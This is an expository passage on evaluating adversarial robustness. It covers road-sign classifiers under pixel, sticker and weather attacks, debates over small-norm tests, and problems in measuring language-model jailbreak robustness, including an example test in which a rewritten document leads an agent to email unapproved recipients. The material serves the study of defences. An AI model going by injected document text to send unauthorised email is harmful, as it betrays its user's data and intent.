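| 3,000 independent photographs of signs from the car's expected routes | With no mistakes, an error rate below 0.1% on such signs, at 95% confidence | Improving ordinary accuracy before anything else | Attackers, and signs on other routes |
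| White-box pixel attacks at many budgets | The classifier withstands these attacks better than others tested in the same way | Its answers are unstable close to ordinary pictures | Stickers, weather and better attacks |
| Optimised stickers, printed and photographed from many positions | These testers could not exceed the claimed failure rate | Withdrawing the claim about stickers | Larger stickers and other designs |
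| Mud, snow, fading and shadows that the developers have not seen | Robustness extends beyond the changes used in training | The training fitted familiar changes too closely | Changes that nobody thought of |
| Covered, fallen and missing signs, with the whole car | The car can manage without a reading | The car needs a map or other sensors | Signs that the classifier misreads with confidence |

The sticker test is the most expensive. Even if no sticker succeeds, the company needs about 300 independently chosen signs to support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and it has to photograph each one repeatedly. It could simulate most of the signs and print a smaller number to check the simulation, but the claim would then depend on how realistic the simulation is.

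If the classifier resists pixel changes but misreads signs with stickers, the company has to drop its claim. If it fails on pixel changes but passes the sticker test, the company can keep the claim for now. The pixel result should still worry the company, because it shows that small changes to ordinary pictures can cause errors, and a better sticker design might cause them too.

### Whether small-norm tests are worth running

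The pixel attack is the hardest part of the plan to justify, since a vandal can't control the individual pixels in a car's camera. Carlini and colleagues accept that such tests don't match real threats. They defend the tests because the problem is defined precisely enough to show whether a defence works, and because a network that fails under small perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

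The second argument is certain to hold only if the real attacker can also make the small pixel changes. Someone who uploads a file can set every pixel, but someone who puts stickers on an object cannot, so a classifier could in principle fail the pixel test and still resist every sticker.

Gilmer and colleagues object that Goodfellow's group chose the problem in 2014 as a toy example that was easy to measure, hoping that its solutions would carry over to other problems. Instead, the best defences were trained directly on the measure and didn't generalise. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrate this with the MNIST network of Mądry's group, which nobody had broken under the group's own rules. When they allowed changes of any size, but only to the background around the digits, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing randomly placed lines across a digit also fooled it, after a median of six attempts.

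They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an ordinary mistake. The defended road-sign classifier in the example above misreads 3% of unaltered signs, three times as many as the undefended one, so it is more vulnerable to this attacker. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much the number of errors matters. An attacker also cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method produces one predictable image for each original, a negligible fraction of all possible images, yet it fools most undefended networks.

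*Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" and lacked tools to study them.

Kang and colleagues found that training on small L-infinity perturbations tripled the average score against the six other attacks, so the networks learned something general. Past a certain point, however, better scores against L-infinity perturbations came with worse scores against the other attacks. Small-norm tests are therefore useful for refuting claims of general robustness and for comparing training methods, but they are a poor model of most real attackers. Developers who want to make a claim about security need to test the changes their attackers would make.

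### Language models

Researchers working on images could at least agree on a toy problem. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on language models has no agreed toy problem, so another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

A robustness evaluation has to specify which inputs the attacker may use. If an attacker replaces a stop sign with a speed limit sign, a road sign classifier should change its answer, so the evaluator has to limit the attacker to changes that preserve the correct label. A rule that a language model should never give instructions for building explosives applies to every input, so there is no original to stay close to, and researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Yet some successful attacks are trivial, as when a user supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, and there is no accepted standard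 for which inputs should count.

Success is also hard to define because "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas a label is either right or wrong. People without expert knowledge struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. Researchers often use another language model as the judge, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge may get a nearly perfect score without protecting against the cases the judge misses. The evaluator must also check that the model is still useful, since a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request. Results are hard to reproduce because companies update their models without announcing it.

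Rando and colleagues consider several replies:

- Researchers may finally be studying the real problem instead of a toy one. Rando and colleagues agree that researchers could have invented artificial limits for text, such as a maximum number of changed words, and mostly chose not to.
- Preventing a forbidden answer could be easier than classifying images, because the model never has to decide when that answer is appropriate. But the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to establish that a model will never reveal it.
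- Several layers of safeguards may make failures rare enough. They accept that this protects users, but complicated and secret systems also prevent outsiders from testing them rigorously.
- Newer models seem harder to attack. They think this may be true of typical attempts, while most models still fail against a determined attacker.

The argument is strongest for broad properties such as harmlessness, but many language tasks do have a simple test of success. Each pair of sentences in HANS has a correct answer, and a program can check whether an AI agent sent an email that its user had not authorised. The contrast with images is also weaker than it seems. Image research had a clear boundary only because researchers used the pixel budget as a convenient substitute for the real one. If the carmaker includes stickers, mud and bags, it has no complete list of allowed changes either.

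Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers state whether they want to expose a real vulnerability or advance scientific understanding. An attack on a loosely defined target can still be valuable if the harm is clear. For scientific work, they prefer narrower problems with measurable results. For example, an evaluator might give an agent 50 fixed office tasks, let the attacker rewrite at most 200 words of one document, and count the runs in which the agent emails someone outside an approved list. A low count would support a claim about those tasks and that limit, but it would not show that the agent is safe with longer documents or avoids other kinds of harm.
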